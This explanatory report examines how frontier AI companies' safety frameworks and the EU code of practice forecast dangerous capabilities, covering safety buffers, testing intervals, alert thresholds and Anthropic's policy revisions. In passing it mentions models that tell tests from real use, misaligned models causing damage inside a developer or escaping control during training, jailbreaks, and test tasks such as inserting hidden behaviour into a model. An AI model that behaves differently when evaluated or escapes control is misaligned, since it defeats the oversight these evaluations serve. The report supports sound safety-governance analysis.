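# Forecasting Dangerous AI Capabilities in Company Safety Frameworks

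## What a forecast adds to a capability evaluation

Companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") AI models test each new one for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or doing the work of AI researchers. A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company says in advance what it will do if a model has such an ability. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had published theirs, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

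Most frameworks are built around a company's promise to strengthen its safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold. The company sets this threshold at a level of dangerous ability where its ordinary precautions would no longer be enough. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for instance, is a model that gives a novice meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, the company runs capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do in one domain. The stronger safeguards include tighter security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which anyone could copy to obtain it) and limits on what users can get out of it. OpenAI will not release a model at High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk.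 At its upper level, Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

All of this depends on the tests, which differ a good deal in the time and money they take and in how strong their evidence is. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, describes a range of them. Automated question sets, used mostly to compare a new model with an older one, take days. Tests of a specific skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work, take from a few days to a couple of weeks. In the most realistic tests, novices carry out a harmless version of a whole sequence of steps, some with the model and some without. These are so expensive that the Forum doubts whether developers can run them for every model.

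### What a test can establish

A model's score depends on how much effort testers put into elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance through better prompts, extra training, software tools or more computation per task. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a class of software flaws called buffer overflows. Another team, Project Naptime, then put the same model inside better supporting software ("scaffolding"), and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

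A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model that fails a task may be able to complete it with a method the testers didn't think of. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes failures even harder to interpret. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons.

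A forecast states an expectation about a capability that nobody has yet measured, with a date or a condition attached and preferably a probability. "There is a 30% chance that our next model will pass this test" is a forecast, and "our current model fails it" is an evaluation result. The two can differ without contradicting each other, as they did at Anthropic in November 2026. One of the company's thresholds concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents that the company dated a day apart. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. In a stock-market filing, it declared the threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress.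 The statement in the filing includes no probability, which will make it hard to score afterwards.

### Why a test result expires

Developers need forecasts as well as tests because models change after they are tested, new models follow them, and safeguards are slow to build. Each of these leaves a gap between what a test measures and what the developer needs to know.

A model may improve after it is tested. GPT-4 Turbo went from 5% to 71% through changes only to the software around it. Improvements made after the main training run are called post-training enhancements, and Bengio and colleagues report that they account for a growing part of the progress in AI. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests that developers leave room for better techniques or treat a result as valid for a limited time, since outsiders often find new ways to use a model soon after its release. *AI Companies Should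 Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) similarly recommends reading each result as a lower bound and keeping a conservative margin. That is sensible, but to choose the size of the margin, developers have to forecast how much better the model could get, whether or not they write the forecast down.

The developer may also train a stronger model before the next round of tests. Frameworks often measure the gap between models in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the old result with half the computation, a training run of the same size counts as twice the effective compute. Barnett and Thiergart point out that some frameworks extend the term to anything that makes models more capable, including post-training enhancements, so a doubling in one framework may not be the same as a doubling in another.

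For risks that can arise before a model's release, a developer needs some idea of the evaluation results before it starts the training run. A spy can steal the weights during training, and a model with misaligned aims could do damage inside the company that built it. For other risks, testing the finished model before release is early enough. A criminal with few resources, for example, can misuse a model only once he has access to it.

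Safeguards also take time to build. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method for finding "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model past its protections, that would match what all the participants in its public reward programme could find together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date as 6 October 2026, well ahead of the January 2027 target but more than seven months after the start. A company that began such work on the day a test came back positive would have to hold the model back for most of a year or release it without the protection. Holding a model back puts a company at a disadvantage in this industry. Late in 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards first. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,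 called six weeks substantial in a field where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

A forecast used to prepare safeguards has to look far enough ahead to leave time to build them. It also has to be specific enough to show which safeguards to build, and forecasts can be that specific only about the near future. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), it is feasible to set thresholds for current and near-future models, but difficult to anticipate which safeguards will suit capabilities far beyond the present frontier.

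### Existing models and future models

Barnett and Thiergart, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, base their critique on the difference between evaluating an existing model and forecasting a future one. Evaluators can interact with an existing model by retrying a failed task, fine-tuning the model or giving it better tools. They can't yet interact with a future model, so any claim about it is an inference from its predecessors.

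*Declare and Justify*, a companion paper by Barnett and Thiergart (2024), describes the two procedures. For an existing model, evaluators list the ways it could cause harm, design proxy tasks (safe stand-ins for the harmful ones), and try to get the model to do them. If it succeeds, they trigger some action, such as withholding release. For a future model, evaluators list the harms that later systems could cause, decide which lesser abilities, called precursors, would appear before the dangerous ones, and design proxy tasks for those precursors. If today's model can do these tasks, they stop development or deployment until precautions are in place.

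How far a company can rely on each procedure depends on the danger. To assess the risk of human misuse, evaluators have to be better than the attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, and they can give themselves an advantage, for instance by testing a version without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is feasible in principle but think current evaluations fall short of it. To assess the risk from a model that acts on its own, evaluators would have to get close to the true limit of what it can do, and no method exists for confirming that they have. The type of danger matters for forecasting too. The test before release can still reveal an unexpected jump in a capability for misuse, but if the danger is that the model escapes control during training or internal use, the first sign of the jump may be the accident itself.

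They conclude that evaluations cannot reliably forecast the specific capabilities of future systems. This is probably right if "reliably" means well enough to base a safety claim on. But companies also use forecasts for lower-stakes decisions, such as when to start work on a safeguard, where a false alarm wastes some months of engineering. A forecast may be good enough to justify starting that work early even if it is too weak to justify skipping a test.

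### The precursor assumption

The hope is that precursors will provide early warning, because dangerous abilities are difficult and build on easier ones that should appear first. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) defines precursory capabilities as smaller components that a model needs before it can have the high-impact ability, and proposes using them as "penultimate redlines". In practice, the term is also used more loosely. Microsoft's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists general reasoning, long-context reasoning, spatial understanding and advanced software engineering among its precursors to high-risk capabilities. These broad skills tend to improve along with dangerous ones, but nobody has shown that each is necessary for, say, designing a pathogen.

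In *Declare and Justify* the two authors break the assumption into parts, and most of their objections come down to four:

- The precursor may not be necessary. A model will probably write simple programs before it can hide a back door in complicated code, but for most dangerous abilities no method establishes such an order. If a model reaches the ability by another route, the warning never comes.
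- The gap may be too small. Developers need enough time and computation between the precursor and the danger for a scheduled test to fall in between, and nobody can predict the size of the gap.
- Developers may track the wrong inputs. Data quality, architecture and training methods raise capability as well as raw computation does.
- Forecasters had no track record when the paper appeared in 2024, and there may be too few generations of models left before dangerous ones arrive to build one up.

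More frequent testing helps if the warning fails only because the dangerous ability follows the precursor sooner than expected. But no testing schedule helps if a third factor, such as a new training method, produces both together, because there is then no time between them to run a test.

A developer who relies on precursors should provide some evidence that they work, although none of this shows that they usually fail. Researchers have begun to collect such evidence on a small scale. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a warning signal that combines the activity of an internal circuit on which the later ability depends with a graded score for the model's behaviour, because either one alone gave false alarms in some conditions. The full ability appeared at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the point in training at which the combined signal fired. If the signal fired at step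 10,000, for example, the ability would appear between steps 11,100 and 13,600. To set such an interval, the experimenters trained the same model many times from different random starting points. This is hardly feasible for a frontier model, and the paper lists applicability at the frontier as not established.

### Where the pairing came from

The idea of reading test results together with forecasts was circulating by autumn 2023. The clearest early statement is the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), published shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November. It collected practices that some companies already followed and others that academics and campaigners were considering, but didn't require any of them.

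The UK government suggested that the risk assessment for a new model draw on evaluation results, evidence from earlier models and expert forecasts, because the science of evaluation was too young for any fixed set of tests to catch every risk reliably. It also suggested "buffer thresholds", set deliberately below the level of real concern so that a developer would act before a model passed that level. Testing would continue throughout a model's life. Before training, the developer would test predecessor models to see how dangerous abilities grow with size. During training it would test again, partly to find "inaccuracies in pretraining predictions". After release it would repeat the tests at intervals, especially when a major update had made the old results obsolete. The tests during training are especially relevant to forecasting because they can show, on the record, that a forecast was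 wrong.

### The methods and their inputs

Developers and outside researchers now have several ways of getting from a test result to a statement about the future. One of the newer proposals starts from a mismatch of speeds. Models advance from week to week, while a large study of how much a model helps human subjects with a harmful task can take months. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests reusing the old studies by fitting a regression,

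$$U \sim \beta_1 BM_1 + \beta_2 BM_2 + \dots + \beta_n BM_n,$$

where $U$ is the measured uplift (the improvement in people's performance when they have the model), each $BM$ is a model's score on a public benchmark, and each $\beta$ expresses how far a change in that score shifts the uplift. For a new model one would enter its benchmark scores and read off an estimate. The obvious difficulty is data: every human study supplies only a few points, and a regression with many benchmarks needs many.

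The table compares this proposal with the other methods. In the table, a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long a skilled human takes. A capability index is a single score computed from a model's results on many benchmarks.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor tests | Results on easier abilities that should appear first | A warning, or a provisional all-clear until the next test |
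| Safety buffer | The feared level of capability and the growth expected between tests | A lower test result at which the developer must act |
| Allowance for later improvement | A test result and past gains from tools, fine-tuning or extra computation | An estimate of what the same model could do some months later |
| Scaling laws | Scores of smaller or earlier models and the computation that went into them | A predicted score for a planned model |
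| Trends over time | Time horizons or index scores of successive models, by release date | A date at which the trend reaches a given level |
| Regression on benchmarks | Benchmark scores and older studies with human subjects | An estimate of uplift for a new model |
| Expert judgement | Answers from specialists or practised forecasters, singly or in panels | A probability or a range of dates |
| Threshold on the speed of progress | Measurements of how fast capabilities are improving, and why | A finding that progress has, or has not, passed a stated rate |

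## What company frameworks say about forecasting

Companies differ in whether they promise to forecast dangerous capabilities and in how much depends on their forecasts. In the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic made an unusually explicit promise to forecast them, which it has since dropped.

### Anthropic's informal forecasts

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic used fixed numbers to plan ahead, including a sixfold safety buffer and a round of tests every three months. It dropped the buffer in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it did so because new research could make specific methods obsolete and the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to predict confidently how large a gap was needed between a current model and a capability threshold.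 Instead, staff would informally estimate how further training and research would change a model's abilities and its scores on the same tasks.

Replacing a buffer with a direct estimate of the improvement is slightly odd, because anyone who can't predict well enough to choose the buffer will also struggle to make the estimate. But staff can revise an explicit estimate for each model and, if they write it down, check later whether it was right.

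The full requirement appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Anthropic had to carry out a "comprehensive assessment" when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months of better fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. To pass a model, the company had to do four things:

- make a compelling case that it had identified the most likely and most consequential ways for each dangerous capability to cause harm;
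- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
- demonstrate that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources, working on a version without safety training, couldn't get sufficiently useful results from it;
- make "informal forecasts" of how likely further training and elicitation were to improve the test results before the next comprehensive round.

In a footnote, Anthropic called for estimates of how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve and how the model would perform on the same tasks when the next round of testing began. For example, if a model solved 30% of a set of virology problems in May and the next round began in November, Anthropic's staff would estimate how many it could solve in November with the techniques available then.

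The forecasters could have checked their forecasts against the next round of tests and learned from their mistakes every few months. But the clause did not commit Anthropic to giving numerical probabilities, publishing the estimates or comparing them with later results. Without those steps, outsiders can't tell whether the forecasts were accurate.

It is also unclear how much depended on the forecasts. If Anthropic could not meet the requirements, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold and move it to the next level of safeguards, called ASL-3. On paper, a missing forecast could therefore have led to stricter safeguards. An alarming forecast had no such defined effect, because Anthropic only had to make the forecasts and no value counted as a failure. In the same footnote, the company called both estimates open research questions and hoped to improve them until it could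 rely on them for risk judgements, which it evidently could not do in May 2025.

Anthropic did not yet trust its formal forecasts, which supplemented the assessment, but its decision to keep ordinary safeguards still depended on a prediction. It had to judge whether the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", and that required some view of which advances would be surprising. The company left a margin for less surprising advances because outsiders might steal a model in the months after testing, or modify it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, and so push it over the threshold. It acknowledged that these effects were very difficult to estimate.

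The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, had some discretion to act on such a judgement. If a model tested just below a threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the stronger safeguards were ready.

Anthropic had already cut back on planning ahead in another way. Until March 2025, it was committed to defining the evaluations for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It dropped this commitment because, it said, capability thresholds don't naturally come in discrete levels. Instead, it promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. This is more flexible, but it no longer requires Anthropic to have the next tests ready early.

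### What replaced the forecasts

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic has amended it several times since, and version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, contains no forecasting step. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it describes how its models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about their capabilities and behaviour, and the safeguards in place. It also explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

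In one item of the required contents, titled "Looking forward", Anthropic promises only to outline its plans for monitoring and reducing the risks over time. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used the same wording. Despite its title, the item does not replace the forecasts, because Anthropic can satisfy it by listing planned safeguards without saying what its next model will be able to do.

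The forward-looking part of a report can also be very short. In the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the "Looking forward" part of the chapter on misaligned models starts on page 74, and the next part starts on page 75. The chapter lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, a possibility that makes forecasts more useful but also less reliable.

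Anthropic's policy no longer requires a written forecast, but there is still a gap between one assessment and the next. In July 2026 Anthropic changed its rules so that a report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The company said it wants these reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay applicable for several months. A report can stay applicable that long only if the models change little or change in ways its writers allowed for, so someone still has to judge how the models are likely to change.

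Anthropic's main protection against a sudden change is to publish an extra analysis between reports. It does this when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. In the second case, the public may learn of a jump a month after the company does. The extra analysis is useful, but it gives no lead time for building safeguards.

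When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it did not say why it had removed the forecasts, but its general reasons for the rewrite are relevant. The company had found its capability thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but it couldn't tell from its tests whether they had crossed it. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous.

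These complaints about evaluations are at least as serious for forecasts. If someone predicts that a model will cross a threshold by December, and in December experts can't agree whether it has, nobody can tell whether the prediction was right. Forecasting the score on a named test avoids this problem, but as the biology tests show, a high score may not settle whether the model is dangerous.

Incentives may also have mattered. The old policy implied that Anthropic would pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that part of the company's case for change was that declaring a threshold reached could bring very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave it a reason not to declare one. The same incentive would discourage candid forecasts, because Anthropic would be announcing those obligations months ahead. Version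 3.0 removed the implied promise to pause, so Anthropic should now have less reason to avoid honest forecasts, but unfortunately it also removed the requirement to make them.

In their analysis for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, Williams and Freund don't discuss the forecasting step. They began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive, mainly because the Risk Reports and the published Frontier Safety Roadmap make Anthropic's reasoning and plans more visible. They still worry that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also point out that the old policy specified safeguards for two levels beyond current capabilities, while the new one specifies them only for the next level.

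The Roadmap partly makes up for this by setting goals for improving safeguards. But Anthropic describes these goals as "ambitious but achievable", which is a standard for the company's effort. Anthropic could meet such a goal and still finish the safeguard too late for the model that needs it.

### Where Anthropic's expectations still count

Anthropic no longer has to make routine forecasts, but forecasts still have a role in its threshold for automated AI research. Under version 3.0, the threshold would have been reached once Anthropic determined that a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Under version 3.4, one way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of progress, if certain other conditions hold. An expected doubling can therefore be enough, as it was in the November 2026 determination. The policy does not specify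 a time period for the expectation, a minimum probability or a forecasting method.

The determination can affect whether Anthropic must obtain a full external review, which is required when a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. The same definition governs Anthropic's commitments concerning competitors. But the definition applies to individual models, and Anthropic based its November determination on models it had not yet built, so it is not obvious which existing model, if any, now counts as highly capable.

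Anthropic makes forecasts about its future models but keeps some of them confidential. Zinner notes that METR, which assessed the company's pace of AI research, listed "forecasts of metrics for future models" among the material it couldn't share because of redactions. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic doesn't say which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when.

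Publishing a detailed forecast of the next model's performance may reveal to a competitor which methods are working, but some outside scrutiny is still possible. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. A company could similarly give its forecasts to a reviewer, who would later publish how accurate they had been without publishing the forecasts themselves.

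### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

OpenAI originally had a more definite use for forecasts. In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, it promised to forecast how risks would develop so that it would have lead time for safety and security measures. If a model reached High risk before safeguards were applied, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company had to harden its security by the time the model reached that level. If it forecast Critical risk, it had to have safeguards ready that would reduce the risk to High or lower.

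Under this arrangement, a forecast could trigger work on safeguards, but the wording did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be. A company could reasonably start hardening its security at either a 10% or a 90% chance of reaching High within a year.

OpenAI replaced the beta in April 2025. In the second version, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and other evidence and judges whether a model has reached High or Critical capability. That judgement determines which safeguards are required. The second version therefore relies more than the beta did on findings about existing models, and the lead time depends on how early the company makes them.

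In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said it might test more often, or move its alert thresholds, if the rate of progress suggested that its safety buffer was no longer adequate, but it did not commit to either change. To apply this policy, the company would have to track how fast models are improving and project that rate forward to the next tests.

Microsoft uses the term "leading indicators" for the broad skills that it treats as precursors to dangerous capabilities. Under its framework of February 2025, it tests its most advanced models for these skills and, if a model's results are strong enough, examines that same model more deeply. To learn about the next model, Microsoft would have to compare the indicators across several generations and extend the trend.

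Under METR's more specific template for such frameworks, a developer would use scaling laws (formulas relating a model's performance to the computation used to train it) to forecast how much computation a model would need to cross a threshold. This has a practical advantage over forecasting a date because the developer decides how large its next training run will be and can compare that size with the forecast before starting.

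### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for dated forecasts. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

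Signatories divide each systemic risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and include at least one tier that their model has not yet reached. In their frameworks, they must estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they may draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other companies. They must also justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

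This forecast is more useful than the one in Anthropic's old clause. Anthropic estimated how a model's test results might change before the next round of testing, while a signatory to the code estimates when one of its models will reach a more dangerous tier, which it needs to know to schedule work on safeguards. The choice of format is a weakness, though, because a company can answer "between 2027 and 2030" without saying how likely that range is. Such an answer will be hard to score unless the event falls well outside the range.

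The code also lists forecasts of general trends, such as those in algorithmic efficiency, computation, data and energy use, as one way to gather background information about a risk, alongside literature reviews and expert interviews. These forecasts can inform predictions of capability, but they don't directly predict what a model will be able to do. Signatories choose the methods appropriate to the risk, so this is a much weaker duty than the timeline estimate.

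Neither duty makes a particular release depend on the forecast. A signatory that expects to reach the next tier in six months has to say so in its framework, but the code's other requirements determine whether it may proceed with its current model. The public might not see the estimate. Signatories give the EU's AI Office access to their full frameworks, but they only have to publish a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

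Because of the code, the missing forecasting step in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't prove that the company has stopped forecasting. When legal requirements go beyond its voluntary policy, Anthropic handles them in separate documents. Part of the forecasting duty therefore moves from a policy that Anthropic can rewrite by itself to a code whose terms it shares with its competitors.

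| Company or document | Subject of the forecast | Period | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Better elicitation and later results on the same tests | Until the next comprehensive assessment | Required part of the assessment, but no forecast value triggered action |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No routine forecast; an expected doubling of AI progress can count towards one threshold | None stated | Can meet the threshold for automated AI research |
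| OpenAI, beta framework of 2023 | Development of risks, including future High or Critical risk | Long enough to prepare safeguards | A forecast of High or Critical triggered preparation |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Whether progress will outrun the safety buffer | Until the next tests | The company may test more often or move its alert thresholds |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | No dated forecast; leading indicators of dangerous capabilities | None stated | Strong results lead to deeper testing |
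| METR's template | Computation needed to cross a threshold | Up to the training run that would cross it | Depends on the developer that adopts it |
| EU code of practice | Date of a model beyond the highest risk tier reached so far | Up to that date | Required in the framework, but no release depends on it directly |

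## Safety buffers, alert thresholds and testing intervals

A safety buffer is the gap between the test result that triggers action and the higher level of capability that a company considers dangerous. The company tests often enough that, at the expected rate of progress, a model just under the trigger can't reach the dangerous level before the next round. The buffer therefore depends on a forecast of how fast models will improve. If they improve faster than the company assumed, a model can pass both the trigger and the dangerous level between two tests, and the company gets no warning.

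### Anthropic's rule of 4x and 6x

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities every time their effective compute grew fourfold, including during training runs. It would also test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a buffer of 6x, so a model that only just triggered the tests should need about six times as much effective compute to reach the level that called for stronger safeguards. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the testing interval so that training could continue during the tests, which can be slow because serious ones often require fine-tuning the model first.

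The worst case is a model that scores just under the trigger. Suppose its effective compute is 1, the next test is due at 4, and the model would reach the capability level Anthropic fears at about 6. The next test will show that the model has passed the trigger, but by then most of the buffer is gone, and effective compute can grow only about another 1.5 times (6/4) before the model reaches that level.

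How long this lasts depends on the rate of growth. If effective compute grows $g$-fold a year, it grows by a factor of $g^t$ in $t$ years. A buffer of size $B$ runs out when $g^t = B$, so it lasts

$$t = \frac{\ln B}{\ln g}$$

years. Suppose, for illustration, that effective compute grows ninefold a year. A 6x buffer then lasts $\ln 6 / \ln 9 \approx 0.82$ years, or about 9.8 months, and fourfold growth takes about 7.6 months. In the worst case, the company has the difference, about 2.2 months, to finish its tests and stop training. With faster growth, all these periods get shorter:

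| Growth in effective compute per year | Time to grow 6x (the whole buffer) | Time to grow 4x (between tests) | Time left in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 15.5 months | 12.0 months | 3.5 months |
| 9-fold | 9.8 months | 7.6 months | 2.2 months |
| 20-fold | 7.2 months | 5.6 months | 1.6 months |
| 81-fold | 4.9 months | 3.8 months | 1.1 months |

If growth accelerates to 81-fold a year, or ninefold every six months, progress is twice as fast and every period in the table halves. A company that keeps its 6x buffer appears as cautious as before but has half the time to react.

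The calendar rule would often have given Anthropic more time than this. At ninefold growth a year, effective compute grows by a factor of only about 1.7 in three months, so a model just under the trigger would still have about 3.5x of the buffer, or 6.8 months, left at the next quarterly test.

A large training run can use up the buffer much faster. Suppose a company starts a 90-day run that will end at 12 times the effective compute of its last model, which scored just under the trigger. If the computation accumulates evenly, the run reaches 4x on day 30 and 6x on day 45, which leaves the evaluators 15 days. This is a simplification, partly because a half-trained model may lack abilities that later stages of training bring out. Anthropic recognised this problem but still committed to fine-tuning and testing models partway through training.

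Even when it works, the rule provides time to complete the tests, but it may not provide enough time to build a safeguard. Anthropic intended to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. To avoid a pause, a company that tests at intervals of $I$ and needs $L$ years to build a safeguard would need a buffer of

$$B = I \times g^L.$$

The buffer would have to be about 14x if the company tested at every 4x, growth were ninefold a year and a safeguard took seven months to build. The company could also test more often. Anthropic suggested it might test at every 2x for more dangerous levels of capability. With a 6x buffer, this would leave a margin of 3x, or six months at ninefold growth a year.

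### What happened when a test triggered

If a model triggered the tests and Anthropic already had the stronger security measures for the next level, it would activate them and carry on training. If it didn't have them, it would pause training and analyse how dangerous the model really was. Its next step depended on the result:

- If the tests had gone off too early, so that the real buffer was larger than 6x and the model was nowhere near the feared level, Anthropic would write new tests, update its policy and resume training.
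- If the model was close to the feared level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put the corresponding security measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the feared level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

To choose between these responses, staff had to estimate how far the model was from the feared level. They had needed the same estimate to set the buffer, so even with the rule, they soon had to forecast again. Anthropic also promised to make internal forecasts before each training run, including how likely the model was to reach the next safety level, but these were only meant to inform people such as its executives and board, and only the buffer could stop a training run.

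### From compute to test scores

Anthropic expressed its buffer in effective compute, but evaluators measure test scores. To build a 6x buffer into a test, they have to know what score a model with one-sixth of a dangerous model's effective compute would get. No dangerous model exists yet to measure, so they have to work out both how scores rise with effective compute and which score corresponds to real danger.

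Effective compute is an estimate. Anthropic proposed to track it through general measures of capability, such as how well a model predicts text outside its training data. A model that gets slightly better at predicting text may get much better at a particular dangerous task, or may not improve at it at all.

Anthropic connected the two scales only loosely in the policy's placeholder test for autonomy. The test had five tasks, such as writing a simple computer worm or adding a hidden behaviour to another language model, and Anthropic was aiming for tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it triggered the alarm if it passed at least half of the tasks, meaning three of the five. Anthropic said it had chosen 50% as a conservative figure to implement the buffer, but it gave no calculation connecting 50% to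 a factor of six. It also defined the feared level as a 50% success rate on the same tasks, so the buffer seems to have come mainly from counting one success in ten attempts as a pass.

In October 2024, after a year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it hadn't explicitly designed its evaluations in one unnamed domain to establish the 6x buffer. Its techniques couldn't confidently predict the buffer, so it had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions". It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

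Smooth improvement makes it reasonable to believe that a model won't jump the whole buffer at once. But a smooth curve can be steep, and without knowing how steep, nobody can say whether the gap between the trigger and the dangerous level corresponds to 6x, 3x or 20x.

In its review, Anthropic also reported problems with its testing. Its most recent evaluations had finished three days late, which it said had given its teams time to improve their elicitation. Some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had led it to underestimate its models substantially. But a model that scores too low because of poor elicitation is closer to the dangerous capability level than it appears, so the actual safety buffer is smaller than intended.

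Anthropic extended the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. It still required testing at every 4x increase in compute, so the change mainly affected improvements in fine-tuning and tools, which don't necessarily show up as growth in compute. Better tests every six months may well be more useful than hurried ones every three. But a longer interval requires a larger buffer, and in the same revision Anthropic removed the only figure for the buffer's size.

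### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, contained a similar rule. The company aimed to evaluate its models after every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It would design "early warning evaluations" that it was confident a model would pass before coming within a 6x increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a Critical Capability Level. The company roughly estimated that a 6x increase in effective compute corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large.

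Google DeepMind's testing interval was as long as its minimum buffer, at 6x. A model just short of the warning at one test could reach the Critical Capability Level just as the next test was due, leaving no time to respond. Google DeepMind may have intended a larger buffer in practice, since 6x was only a minimum, but it gave no other figure. Anthropic had the same 6x buffer but tested every 4x, which left a margin of 1.5x.

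Google DeepMind planned to have the 2024 framework in operation by early 2025, but the second version, published that February, no longer gave numbers for the testing interval or the safety buffer. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) says the company intends to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might be exceptionally more capable than earlier ones. It also introduces the term "alert threshold" for a test result that signals that a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next round of tests. The idea is the same as before, but without the numbers, outsiders can't calculate how much time the company is allowing itself.

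In spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro became the first Gemini model to reach an alert threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) describes the alert thresholds as "significantly below" the Critical Capability Levels. If a model stays under an alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular tests will reach the corresponding critical level. This depends on what Google DeepMind calls approximate continuity, the assumption that capabilities don't increase suddenly from one model to the next.

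The company had already made one such prediction when it concluded from its tests of Gemini 2.0 that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any Critical Capability Level. It later tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and judged that the model had reached none, but a single success is weak evidence for the method.

Google also used the buffer to decide which tests to skip. When it updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, it repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests. In the other domains, the March version had stayed below the alert thresholds, so Google inferred that the May version was unlikely to have reached a critical level. Buffers are meant to allow this, and it saves a lot of work, but any error in the size of the buffer carries over into the safety assessment of a model that people are already using.

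### The alerts of 2025 and 2026

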